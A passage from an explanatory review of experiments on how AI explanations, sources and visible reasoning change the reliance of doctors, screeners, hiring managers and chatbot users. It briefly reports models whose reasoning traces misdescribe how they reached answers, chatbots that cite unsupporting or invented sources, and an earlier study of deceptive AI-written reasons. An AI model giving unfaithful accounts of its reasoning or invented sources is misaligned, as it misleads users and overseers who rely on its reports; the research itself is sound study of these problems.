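The doctors in Chanda's study always saw the outlines and the named features together, so we can't tell from the results which mattered. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation in a chest X-ray experiment published in the journal *Radiology* in 2024. They recruited 220 US doctors, including 132 radiologists and 88 who worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients with advice from a simulated AI that was right about six of them.

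Some doctors saw a box around the part of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of a patient with that diagnosis, along with a statement that the two X-rays looked similar. Radiologists on the team had prepared both kinds of explanation.

| | Box around a region | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' accuracy when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
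| Doctors' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Doctors clearly did better with boxes when the advice was right. When the AI correctly said that one patient had a broken rib, 64% of doctors who saw a box gave the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those who saw a typical X-ray of someone else's broken rib. A box shows where to look for the fracture, so it is much more help in verifying the answer.

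When the advice was wrong, doctors got about three-quarters of the diagnoses wrong with either kind of explanation. The small difference between the two kinds could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39), and because each doctor saw only two wrong suggestions, the experiment had limited power to detect a real difference.

The researchers also calculated a score for "simple trust", based on how quickly doctors settled on the AI's diagnosis or moved away from it. Boxes raised this score whether the advice was right or wrong. In Lee and See's terms, the score measures reliance. The doctors don't seem to have noticed the effect, since the kind of explanation made no clear difference to their confidence in their diagnoses or to how useful they found the advice. In RSNA's press release, the senior author, Paul Yi, warned radiologists about relying too much on the computer.

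The experiment favors boxes over typical X-rays, but it doesn't show whether explanations are better than none, because every doctor saw one. No doctor worked without the AI either. Some would have misdiagnosed these patients anyway, so not all the errors made after wrong advice can be attributed to the AI.

### Specialists and beginners

Radiologists in the X-ray experiment were better than the other doctors at telling useful advice from useless advice. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated right advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, compared with 0.39 points for the other doctors. When the AI was right, boxes helped radiologists more than typical X-rays did only if the AI reported low confidence. For the other doctors, boxes helped more only if the AI reported high confidence.

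The researchers suggest that non-specialists were swayed by a box shown with confident advice, while radiologists were sceptical of an unconvincing example. But confident advice came with a tighter box or a more typical X-ray, so the doctors may have been responding to the picture rather than the AI's stated confidence. Most participants were still in training, so the study is a weak test of how long experience affects doctors' responses.

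Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. AI help improved experts' and non-experts' performance by similar amounts in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two. In four of the five studies that compared attitudes, experts trusted the AI less than non-experts did or found it less helpful. In two studies, experts were also less likely to follow wrong advice.

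It makes sense for clinicians to trust an AI less when they have less to gain from its advice. Suppose an AI diagnoses 80% of cases correctly, a specialist 90% and a trainee 65%. Copying the AI would lower the specialist's accuracy by 10 percentage points and raise the trainee's by 15. Jackson and colleagues conclude that trust is fairly well calibrated to expertise across groups of clinicians, but that individuals often can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A specialist who distrusts all AI advice will accept fewer of its mistakes but also miss more of its corrections. An earlier experiment found the same trade-off among dermatologists.

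Evidence is mixed on whether experts make better use of explanations. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, doctors with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a special magnifier, gained slightly more from explanations (correlation 0.2). Those who rarely used the technique did best with the plain AI and lost the most accuracy when explanations appeared, perhaps because they were less familiar with the features the explanations named. The eye-tracking study found no such relationship (correlation −0.08), but it measured experience as years in dermatology, which may involve little dermoscopy.

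### How often explanations raise clinicians' trust

In a 2024 review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues found ten studies, published by March 2023, on whether explanations affect clinicians' trust in AI. Explanations raised trust in five studies and could either raise or lower it in two. Two others found no significant effect, and one reached no conclusion. The reviewers rated the risk of bias in every study as moderate or higher.

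Three of the five positive results are weak evidence that explanations increase trust. One study asked pathologists and other professionals whether explanations had increased their trust, and 70% agreed. Another surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it, but people who already trust a system may find its results easier to understand. A third did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. By contrast, an experiment that gave 223 doctors X-rays with and without annotations found little or no effect on trust.

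One of the two mixed studies involved 41 doctors and pharmacists who were prescribing chemotherapy. Explanations made participants more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them identify the wrong ones. Participants also skipped long or repetitive explanations, and several said they would be reluctant to use the tool because some decisions took so much effort to understand.

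Jackson and colleagues' later review found even more mixed results. Of ten studies that measured trust or related attitudes, four found that explanations could improve them, three found that explanations made them worse and three found no effect. In two studies, explanations lowered trust when the AI's advice was wrong, a desirable effect consistent with better calibration. Performance improved in five of 13 studies, did not change in six and declined in two.

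Studies of medical images often find that the AI's answer improves doctors' accuracy more than the explanation does. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when highlighting was added as an explanation. The gain from highlighting was not statistically significant.

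*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that 11 of the 57 studies that measured trust found it appropriately aligned with what the AI could do. Relevant explanations, signals of the AI's confidence and feedback on its performance were among the influences. But three of those 11 studies also found problems such as overreliance, particularly when clinicians found the explanations very reassuring or were short of time.

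### Radiologists with GPT-4

Language models can explain a diagnosis as a colleague would, which might make their reasons easier for doctors to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists and GPT-4, a 2023 model much weaker than today's. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, writing the answer in their own words.

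One group of radiologists had no help. A second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a third saw five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, and a fourth saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without help (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2).

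Only the second comparison tests the explanation, but GPT-4's diagnoses differed between the groups because asking the model to reason step by step also changed its answers. It diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly in that format, 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, and 13 when it listed five possible diagnoses, counting only its first choice. One extra correct diagnosis in 20 could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points, even if the radiologists learned nothing from the reasoning.

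Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. The step-by-step group still did best when they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. But its advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the patients for whom GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats. The second analysis left out many of the patients for whom the format could have mattered most, so it may have missed a real benefit.

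Radiologists also followed wrong diagnoses more often in some formats than in others. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed about 30% of diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 31% of those with little or no explanation. With the list of five, they followed GPT-4's wrong first choice 80% of the time. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so some of this gap may be due to some mistakes being more plausible than others. But step-by-step reasoning apparently didn't make radiologists more likely to follow wrong diagnoses, which is encouraging given how persuasive GPT-3's deceptive reasons were in Danry and colleagues' experiment.

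Access to a good model does not always help doctors. Jackson and colleagues cite a trial in which access to a chatbot did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the chatbot alone did better than the physicians. Only three of the 45 studies in their review used language models, so the evidence on doctors is still limited given how fast the models have changed.

### From written cases to real patients

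Nearly all of this evidence comes from case vignettes, which are descriptions or images of patients the doctor will never treat. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies in real clinical settings. Vignettes let researchers give many doctors the same case and show them bad advice without endangering anyone, but explanations could have larger or smaller effects in practice.

Vignettes may exaggerate the harm from wrong advice because a doctor can't do much to check it. In a hospital, Jabbour's clinicians could have examined the patient again, ordered another test or asked a radiologist. They also saw biased predictions for half of the patients they diagnosed with the AI, and a hospital would hopefully notice a model that bad. But vignettes may also understate the harm, because a doctor in an experiment may be more alert to the AI's influence than a tired doctor near the end of a shift.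 In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, knowing that the researchers wanted to see how an AI might influence their decisions.

Some vignette studies overstate the benefits by leaving out the AI's mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only cases where the advice was right, though it acknowledges that wrong advice could impair performance.

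The mix of patients matters too. Half of the distinct moles in each set in the 2024 melanoma experiment were melanomas, while Chanda and colleagues note in the eye-tracking study that most cases in real clinics are clearly benign. Suppose 10 of 1,000 moles are melanomas, and an AI correctly identifies 81% of the melanomas and 81% of the harmless moles. It will flag about 8 melanomas and 188 harmless moles. An explanation that makes doctors agree with the AI more often could then lead to many unnecessary operations, a harm that is hard to see in an experiment where half of the moles are cancerous.

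A doctor can also get the diagnosis in a vignette wrong but choose a treatment that would help the patient. Doctors in the 2024 melanoma experiment could choose "melanoma", "nevus (leave in)" or "nevus (excise)" (a nevus is a mole). The researchers treated both nevus answers as the same diagnosis, so a doctor who mistook a melanoma for a mole but chose to remove it was counted as wrong, even though the cancer would have been cut out.

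Short experiments may also miss how doctors' behaviour changes over months of using a system. Doctors could learn which explanations to ignore, or stop reading them altogether. Only one study in Jackson and colleagues' review followed clinicians over time. It lasted two weeks, and their adherence to clinical guidelines rose throughout. In real use, doctors can also rely on AI too little. The review cites hospital trials in which clinicians rejected AI recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change.

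## Screening job applicants and innovation proposals

A funder or employer that rejects a good applicant at the first stage seldom hears from them again, so nobody learns that the AI's advice was bad. In medicine, a patient often comes back after a wrong diagnosis, and a later test may correct it. Three experiments tested how explanations change screening decisions, one using real proposals to a funding competition and two using invented job applicants.

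### Health proposals at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for start-ups with a social purpose. It had more than 2,200 applicants in 2024, and its staff normally reject about half at a first screening. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with that year's health competition. The researchers picked 48 of its 531 submissions at random and had 228 people screen them, which produced 3,002 decisions.

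To pass, a proposal had to be complete and intelligible, have at least a prototype, address the competition's question, use technology, and be good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. GPT-4 applied the same five criteria after seeing examples of MIT Solve's past decisions, and recommended passing 20 proposals and failing 28. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, a bare recommendation, or a recommendation with written reasons. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each proposal.

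The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Not shown | Shown alone | Shown with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail | 38% | about 60% | 65% |

Most of the influence came from the recommendation itself, which raised agreement by 19 percentage points. The reasons added only 2 more points, all on proposals that GPT-4 recommended rejecting. Agreement on the other proposals was already so high that reasons could not have raised it much.

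A five-point difference is still enough to matter in a large competition. If GPT-4 had rejected the same share of all 531 submissions, it would have rejected about 310. Screeners would have rejected roughly 15 more of those if they had seen written reasons than if they had seen only its recommendations.

Of the 228 screeners, 156 were students or recent graduates, although some press coverage calls the screeners experienced evaluators. The other 72 were MIT Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates. The 2024 paper found similar effects in both groups, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the result. Screeners in every condition could open an AI-written summary of the proposal, so even the comparison group had access to some AI help.

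### From agreement to the quality of decisions

The 2024 paper mainly measured whether screeners passed or failed a proposal. It argued that creative work has no single right answer and that its quality can be hard to judge even after the idea is carried out. Screeners who saw AI recommendations, with or without reasons, were 9 points more likely to reject a proposal than screeners without AI help. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on one of the two subjective criteria, intelligibility or overall quality, screeners were 12 points more likely to follow its recommendation if it came with reasons. Reasons made no difference on the three factual criteria.

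*The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of that version, described the written reasons as particularly effective because screeners followed them more. But agreement rates can't show whether screeners made better choices when they followed GPT-4 more often.

A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), added a measure of quality. Both groups with AI help reportedly made better decisions than people without it. Written reasons brought no improvement over bare recommendations, and the paper warned that the reasons may lead people to reject more high-potential, unconventional proposals.

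The latest version reaches a firmer conclusion, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*: "black-box recommendations improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". Reasons made screeners especially likely to follow GPT-4's rejections, so they rejected substantially more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced (false negatives). The technology company Okoone, in its account of the research, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, reports that the panel had four members and that screeners also advanced fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected (false positives).

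The two kinds of error can cancel out in an average. Suppose quality means the share of decisions that match the panel's, and it is the same with written reasons as with bare recommendations. Then about half of the extra rejections must have been of proposals the panel wanted to keep. In the example of 310 rejections, written reasons would have led to the rejection of seven or eight more good proposals and about as many weak ones.

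This trade-off is worse than it looks because rejecting a good proposal is final, whereas another set of reviewers will assess a weak proposal that passes.

It isn't clear how much of the benefit of AI help was lost when the AI gave reasons. The sentence Wright quotes could mean that reasons add nothing to a bare recommendation, as the 2025 version reported, or that people who read the reasons did no better than people without AI. Okoone takes the second view and writes that adding an explanation "removed that improvement". All the versions describe the same 228 screeners, so the stronger wording reflects further analysis, not a second experiment.

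The panel is a better standard than GPT-4's own opinion, but a false negative here still shows only that four people disagreed with the rejection, not that the project went on to succeed. The result also depends on how strict GPT-4 was. It gave each proposal a percentage on each test, and the researchers set the pass mark at 75%, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary, so that GPT-4 would reject more than half. With a lower pass mark, GPT-4 would have argued for some of the proposals it argued against, and persuasive reasons might then have let weak proposals through.

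MIT Solve's normal procedure would catch some of these mistakes. Two people screen each proposal separately and discuss it if they disagree. But if both have read the same persuasive case for rejection, they are more likely to make the same mistake.

### Why reasons reduced checking

According to the passage Wright quotes, the reasons worked by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Screeners made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person spots a bad recommendation and ignores it.

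The time limit may have contributed to this. GPT-4 wrote around 200 words of reasons for each test, or about 1,000 words for all five. Reading that much takes four minutes at an ordinary speed, but screeners had only two and a half. They spent no longer on proposals that came with reasons, so any time they spent reading the reasons left less for the proposal itself. With much more time, they might have used the reasons as a list of points to check.

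The 2024 version offers weak evidence for this. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on factual grounds, screeners who clicked around the page more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had seen reasons. But people who already doubt a recommendation will also click more, so this doesn't show that looking more closely changed anyone's mind.

Closer attention to the reasons might not have been enough. MIT Solve later used an AI tool, developed with the same universities, to pass or fail some applications by itself. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that staff audited 80 of those decisions and agreed with 70. In eight of the other ten, the tool had passed an application that people would have failed, which MIT Solve considers the safer kind of error.

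The tool's reasons were much less reliable than its decisions. In 53% of the cases where staff agreed that an application should fail, they found at least one of the tool's listed grounds incorrect. They judged 63% of its written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. A screener who overruled the tool whenever one of its grounds was wrong would therefore overturn about half of its correct rejections. Fok and Weld also describe this problem of AI systems giving bad reasons for right answers.

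### Job applicants with scores that were too low

Many researchers expect explanations to expose an AI's errors, because a wrong answer should look odd once people see the reasons for it. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a German-language online experiment with 218 people. Participants read six CVs for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. An algorithm scored each applicant's fit for the job from 0 to 100%, and participants then gave their own score.

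The correct scores came from a pilot study in which six graduate students in organisational psychology rated twelve applications. The researchers kept six applicants with middling ratings on which the students largely agreed. One had a correct score of 50%, four had 60% and one had 70%. Participants saw the correct score for three of these applicants and a score that was 40% too low for the other three.

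Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and final grade, had raised or lowered the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. In one chart, the final grade greatly lowered an applicant's score, even though the CV on the same page showed an above-average grade. The researchers intended such contradictions to reveal the error.

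The charts had the opposite effect. Participants who saw them stayed closer to the wrong scores than participants who did not, and the charts made little difference when the scores were right. Participants with charts rated their understanding of the algorithm higher, at 3.04 out of 5 compared with 2.58, but did not report trusting it more. Several earlier experiments also found that reliance changed without a change in reported trust.

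The effect was small, with a correlation of −0.17 between seeing a chart and how far people moved from the wrong scores. The analysis was also exploratory, and the paper overstates how certain the result is. It reports p < 0.001 for the difference in the charts' effect between right and wrong scores, but the test statistic it gives (F = 7.40) corresponds to about p = 0.007.

The harm depends on what "40% too low" means. If it means 40 percentage points, an applicant who deserved 60 got 20. Participants moved an average of 27 points from the wrong scores, which would raise this applicant to 47. An employer that interviewed everyone rated 50 or more would then reject this applicant and interview an equally suitable one whose score was correct. If it means 40% of the deserved score, the applicant got 36, and the same adjustment would raise that to 63, close to the deserved 60. The first reading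 is more likely, because Hunsicker and colleagues report that people gave lower final ratings when the algorithm's scores were lower.

### The role of surprise

After each applicant, participants said whether they had expected the algorithm's score. Hunsicker and colleagues call a surprising score an expectation violation. Wrong scores surprised people more than right ones (3.36 compared with 2.74 out of 5), and people trusted the algorithm less after seeing a wrong score (2.53 compared with 2.97).

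The researchers then estimated how much of the effect of wrong scores was due to surprise. Surprise accounted for all of the effect on reported trust, but less than half of the effect on behaviour. People moved 12.3 points further from wrong scores than from right ones, and surprise accounted for 5.3 of those points.

Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the rest is explained by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Anchoring can explain why people didn't fully correct the wrong scores, but it would pull their ratings towards those scores, not away from them. A simpler explanation is that wrong scores are further from what the CV supports. Someone who ignored the algorithm and rated every applicant from the CV would end up further from the wrong scores than from the correct ones, even if nothing surprised them.

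The evidence on surprise is weaker than the evidence on the charts, because the researchers assigned the charts at random but could only ask people about surprise. They asked after participants had given their own ratings, and someone whose rating was very different from the algorithm's may have decided only then that the algorithm's was unexpected. The researchers had also planned a different analysis, and made surprise central to the model while writing the paper.

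Still, the charts were supposed to work by making wrong scores more surprising, and there was no sign that they did. This may be because every bar pointed the same way as the score, so the chart and the score supported each other. Lane and colleagues similarly report that people followed GPT-4 more when its reasons were consistent across the different tests. Participants may also not have compared the bars with the CV. They took less than 13 minutes on average for six CVs and all the questionnaires.

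People also adjusted the correct scores, by an average of 14.7 points according to the paper's results table, or 10 according to its discussion. Those changes could only move the scores further from the students' ratings. But about 40% of participants had recruiting experience, and some of them may have had good reason to disagree with the six students.

### A fact only the person knows

Interviewers learn things from meeting applicants that an AI can't learn from their CVs. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use this knowledge when the AI shows its reasoning.

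Their 752 online participants played hiring managers and decided whether to hire 40 candidates, one at a time. For the first 20, they saw ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For the other 20, they also saw a rating for "personality fit", which stood for what a manager learns by meeting someone. The AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, never saw this rating, and the researchers told participants so. Whether hiring a candidate was correct depended on a formula in which the private fact counted most:

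*Score* = 1 × education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit

A higher score made "hire" more likely to be the right answer. Suppose candidate A is rated 4 for education, 4 for experience and 1 for personality fit, and candidate B is rated 3, 3 and 4. On education and experience alone, A scores 8.8 and B scores 6.6. With personality fit included, A scores 10.3 and B scores 12.6. An AI that doesn't use personality fit will prefer the wrong candidate, even if it has learned the right weights for education and experience.

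Participants didn't see the formula and had to infer the pattern from ten past decisions. They made a first decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw one paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three paragraphs. The researchers designed the task so the AI would be more accurate than people without the private fact but less accurate than people with it.

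| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without the private fact | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with the private fact | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the private fact, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Participants agreed with the AI less when they had relevant information it lacked, as they should have. But those who saw reasoning reduced their agreement less, and their gain from the extra information was 2.0 points smaller with brief reasoning (p = 0.042) and 3.2 points smaller with extensive reasoning (p = 0.002). Three paragraphs of reasoning produced hardly more agreement than one.

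Chen and colleagues describe this as over-trust, but they measured trust as agreement, which is a form of reliance. They asked about trust in AI only in a survey before the task, so the experiment can't show whether reading the reasoning changed anyone's attitude. The 81.7% agreement rate includes many choices people would have made alone, so it isn't the share of decisions the AI influenced.

The smaller gains also partly reflect higher accuracy in the first half, rather than lost knowledge. Each gain is a person's accuracy in the second half minus their accuracy in the first, so it can shrink because the second score is lower or the first is higher. Chen and colleagues write that reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when following the AI was a good idea. Suppose people without reasoning go from 60% to 78% correct, and people with it go from 62% to 77%. The gain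 falls from 18 points to 15, but two of the three missing points come from the higher first score. Reasoning may therefore have harmed decisions in the second half less than the drop in the gain suggests.

The "reasoning" shown to participants was also more one-sided than the model's original text. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw reasoning includes self-checks and signs of uncertainty, which might help people judge when to doubt it. But they found Gemini's text too long to show, so for the extensive version they had a language model rewrite it as three reasons for the final decision, in the style of someone still working it out. The instructions for the brief version ruled out any conclusion such as "difficult to decide". Participants therefore read an argument for the recommendation that looked like open-minded thought. They might have responded differently if the reasoning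 had kept its signs of uncertainty.

Okoone suggests that organisations protect independent judgement by having reviewers record their own assessment before they see the AI's. Chen's participants did this for every candidate. They also had the deciding fact and knew that the AI lacked it, but seeing its reasoning still made them agree with the AI more. Recording a first answer therefore doesn't ensure that people stick to it when they are right.

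## Chatbot answers with explanations, sources and visible reasoning

Unlike the participants in Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment, people who ask a chatbot a question usually hope it knows more than they do, and they get reasons with the answer whether or not they want them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out that language models usually add supporting details to a factual answer and worked steps to a mathematical one. This is probably because developers train the models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer longer responses.

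The reasons a chatbot gives are fluent whether its answer is right or wrong, so they offer readers fewer accidental clues to an error than the badly chosen highlights did in the tweet experiment.

The reasons a chatbot gives are justifications in Biran and Cotton's sense, and may not describe how the model reached its answer. Many users don't make this distinction. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT in 2024, nine thought its responses described fairly accurately how it had reached the answer, often because the text went step by step or cited sources, while three firmly disagreed.

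There is more reason to expect fidelity from a reasoning trace than from reasons written afterwards, because the model produces the trace before the answer and often answers better as a result. But a trace can help a model reach an answer without accurately describing how the model did so. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite two papers whose titles give their main finding, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They also cite experiments in which models gave right answers after traces that meant nothing to a reader, and in which the correctness of the trace was only weakly related to the correctness of the answer. Kim and colleagues add that even developers find fidelity extremely hard to judge, especially without access to the model's internals.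 The reliability of fidelity tests is also in doubt, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a method for checking it. This work shows that a trace can misdescribe what the model did, but not how often the traces of current models do so.

If Fok and Weld are right, an explanation's fidelity matters little to someone who can check the argument on its merits. The experiments below mostly test whether people can do this.

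### Kim and colleagues' experiment with "Theta"

In the 2024 sessions, ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with the wrong answer in 9 of them. When participants repeated the tasks with follow-ups, such as asking ChatGPT to explain its answer differently or telling it that it was wrong, they gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, though their confidence rose more often than it fell.

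Kim and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from "Theta", which the researchers described as a prototype similar to ChatGPT. The researchers had actually prepared Theta's responses in advance, using ChatGPT for the text and Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, for the sources.

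The experiment varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with a paragraph of explanation, and whether it came with three links. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once. They could open the links but not search the web, and they did not learn whether their answers were right. The last column of the table is the average of participants' scores when Theta was right and when it was wrong.

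| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

With nothing added to the answers, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible. This makes the overall scores much lower than they would be for everyday questions, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the scores themselves.

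Explanations raised agreement with Theta by about 9 percentage points when it was right and 7 when it was wrong, averaged over responses with and without sources. Without sources, the rise for wrong answers was only 4.6 points, which could easily be chance, but the comparisons with and without sources together make a real increase likely. Because Theta was right half the time, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy stayed about the same.

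People also found the explanations for wrong answers as good as those for right answers. When responses had an explanation but no sources, people's average rating of how well they justified the answer was 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. An explanation made people more confident in their own final answer whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong. It also left them with fewer questions. When a wrong answer came with no explanation or sources, 65% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation.

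### Sources that few people opened

Without an explanation, sources raised agreement with Theta's right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with its wrong ones by 10, which is what many researchers had hoped explanations would do. Sources still lowered agreement with wrong answers, from 83% to 77%, when the response included an explanation.

Yet people opened a link in only about a quarter of the responses that had any, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer more often than those who did not (37% versus 24%), but still less than half the time. People who choose to open links may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

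Links also affected people who didn't read them. In written comments, 29 participants said they had gone against Theta's answer because it came without sources, and others said that links made an answer more credible. This is risky because a fake or irrelevant link could also make an answer seem credible. All the links in the experiment were real and relevant, and most led to accurate information, but Kim and colleagues warn that chatbots often cite pages that don't support their claims and sometimes invent sources.

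Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, sources alone gave slightly better results than sources with an explanation. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had responded in the same way, they would have scored 69% with sources alone and 74% with sources and an explanation.

Making sources easier to open might help. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict. Each of the 208 participants assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they were given a language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open with a click. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty.

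Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, unless the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence. Low trust may have made people look at the evidence, but reading the evidence could also have lowered their trust.

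In an early trial of the same experiment, testers who were asked whether a claim was true often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore asked instead whether participants would use the AI's prediction or do more research, and limited them to five minutes per claim. People who just want to know whether a claim is true might rely on the documents even more than participants in the final experiment did.

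### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, the answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. In another, the answer was that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, but the explanation gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

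People agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers that had a consistent explanation, about 73% of those with no explanation, and 69.7% of those whose explanation contradicted the answer. A visible contradiction therefore seems to have removed the explanation's persuasive effect, but it lowered agreement only slightly below the rate for answers with no explanation.

The researchers had not planned these contradictions, which arose in the answers to three questions. People might have been less willing to accept wrong answers to those questions even without the contradictions.

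In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by planting the errors themselves. They showed each of 800 online workers a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, with step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest contained a contradiction, an invented detail or a missing step. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

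| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Trust fell most for the errors that people noticed most often, so on average people responded to the quality of the reasoning. They also found contradictions more often than you would expect from Kim and colleagues' results, perhaps because the researchers in this study asked them directly whether there was an error, which chatbots don't normally do.

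Missing steps are harder to notice because there is no text for the reader to question. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 assess the reasoning of six models on similar material, it found missing steps in roughly 56% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these gaps may have been harmless, since people also leave out steps that seem obvious.

Trust was much more closely tied to agreement with the verdict, with a correlation of 0.82, than to the reasoning. The dermatologists in the melanoma experiment showed the same pattern. People often have an opinion on a moral question before they read anything, so if they agree with the verdict, they may have little reason to examine the reasoning.

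### Confident, longer and more persuasive text

Park and colleagues also changed the tone of the reasoning, adding words such as "definitely" and "clear" to some versions and "might" and "perhaps" to others. People reported an error in 50.4% of cases with the cautious wording, 47.0% with the original and 40.5% with the confident wording. Their average trust hardly changed (2.56, 2.70 and 2.70), so an experiment that measured only trust would have missed the effect.

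These percentages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound and reporting an error was a false alarm. Confident wording may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as some correct reports. But its effect was largest for missing steps, which people were already likely to overlook.

Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Cautious wording is useful if it appears when the model is likely to be wrong. Park and colleagues assigned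 tone at random, so in their experiment it didn't indicate whether an answer was likely to be wrong.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether people would rely more on a model if its explanations were more persuasive. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. One group saw only the prediction, while three others also saw an explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style depending on the group. The researchers had told the model to give its prediction before its reasons, so the written reasons could not have helped produce the prediction.

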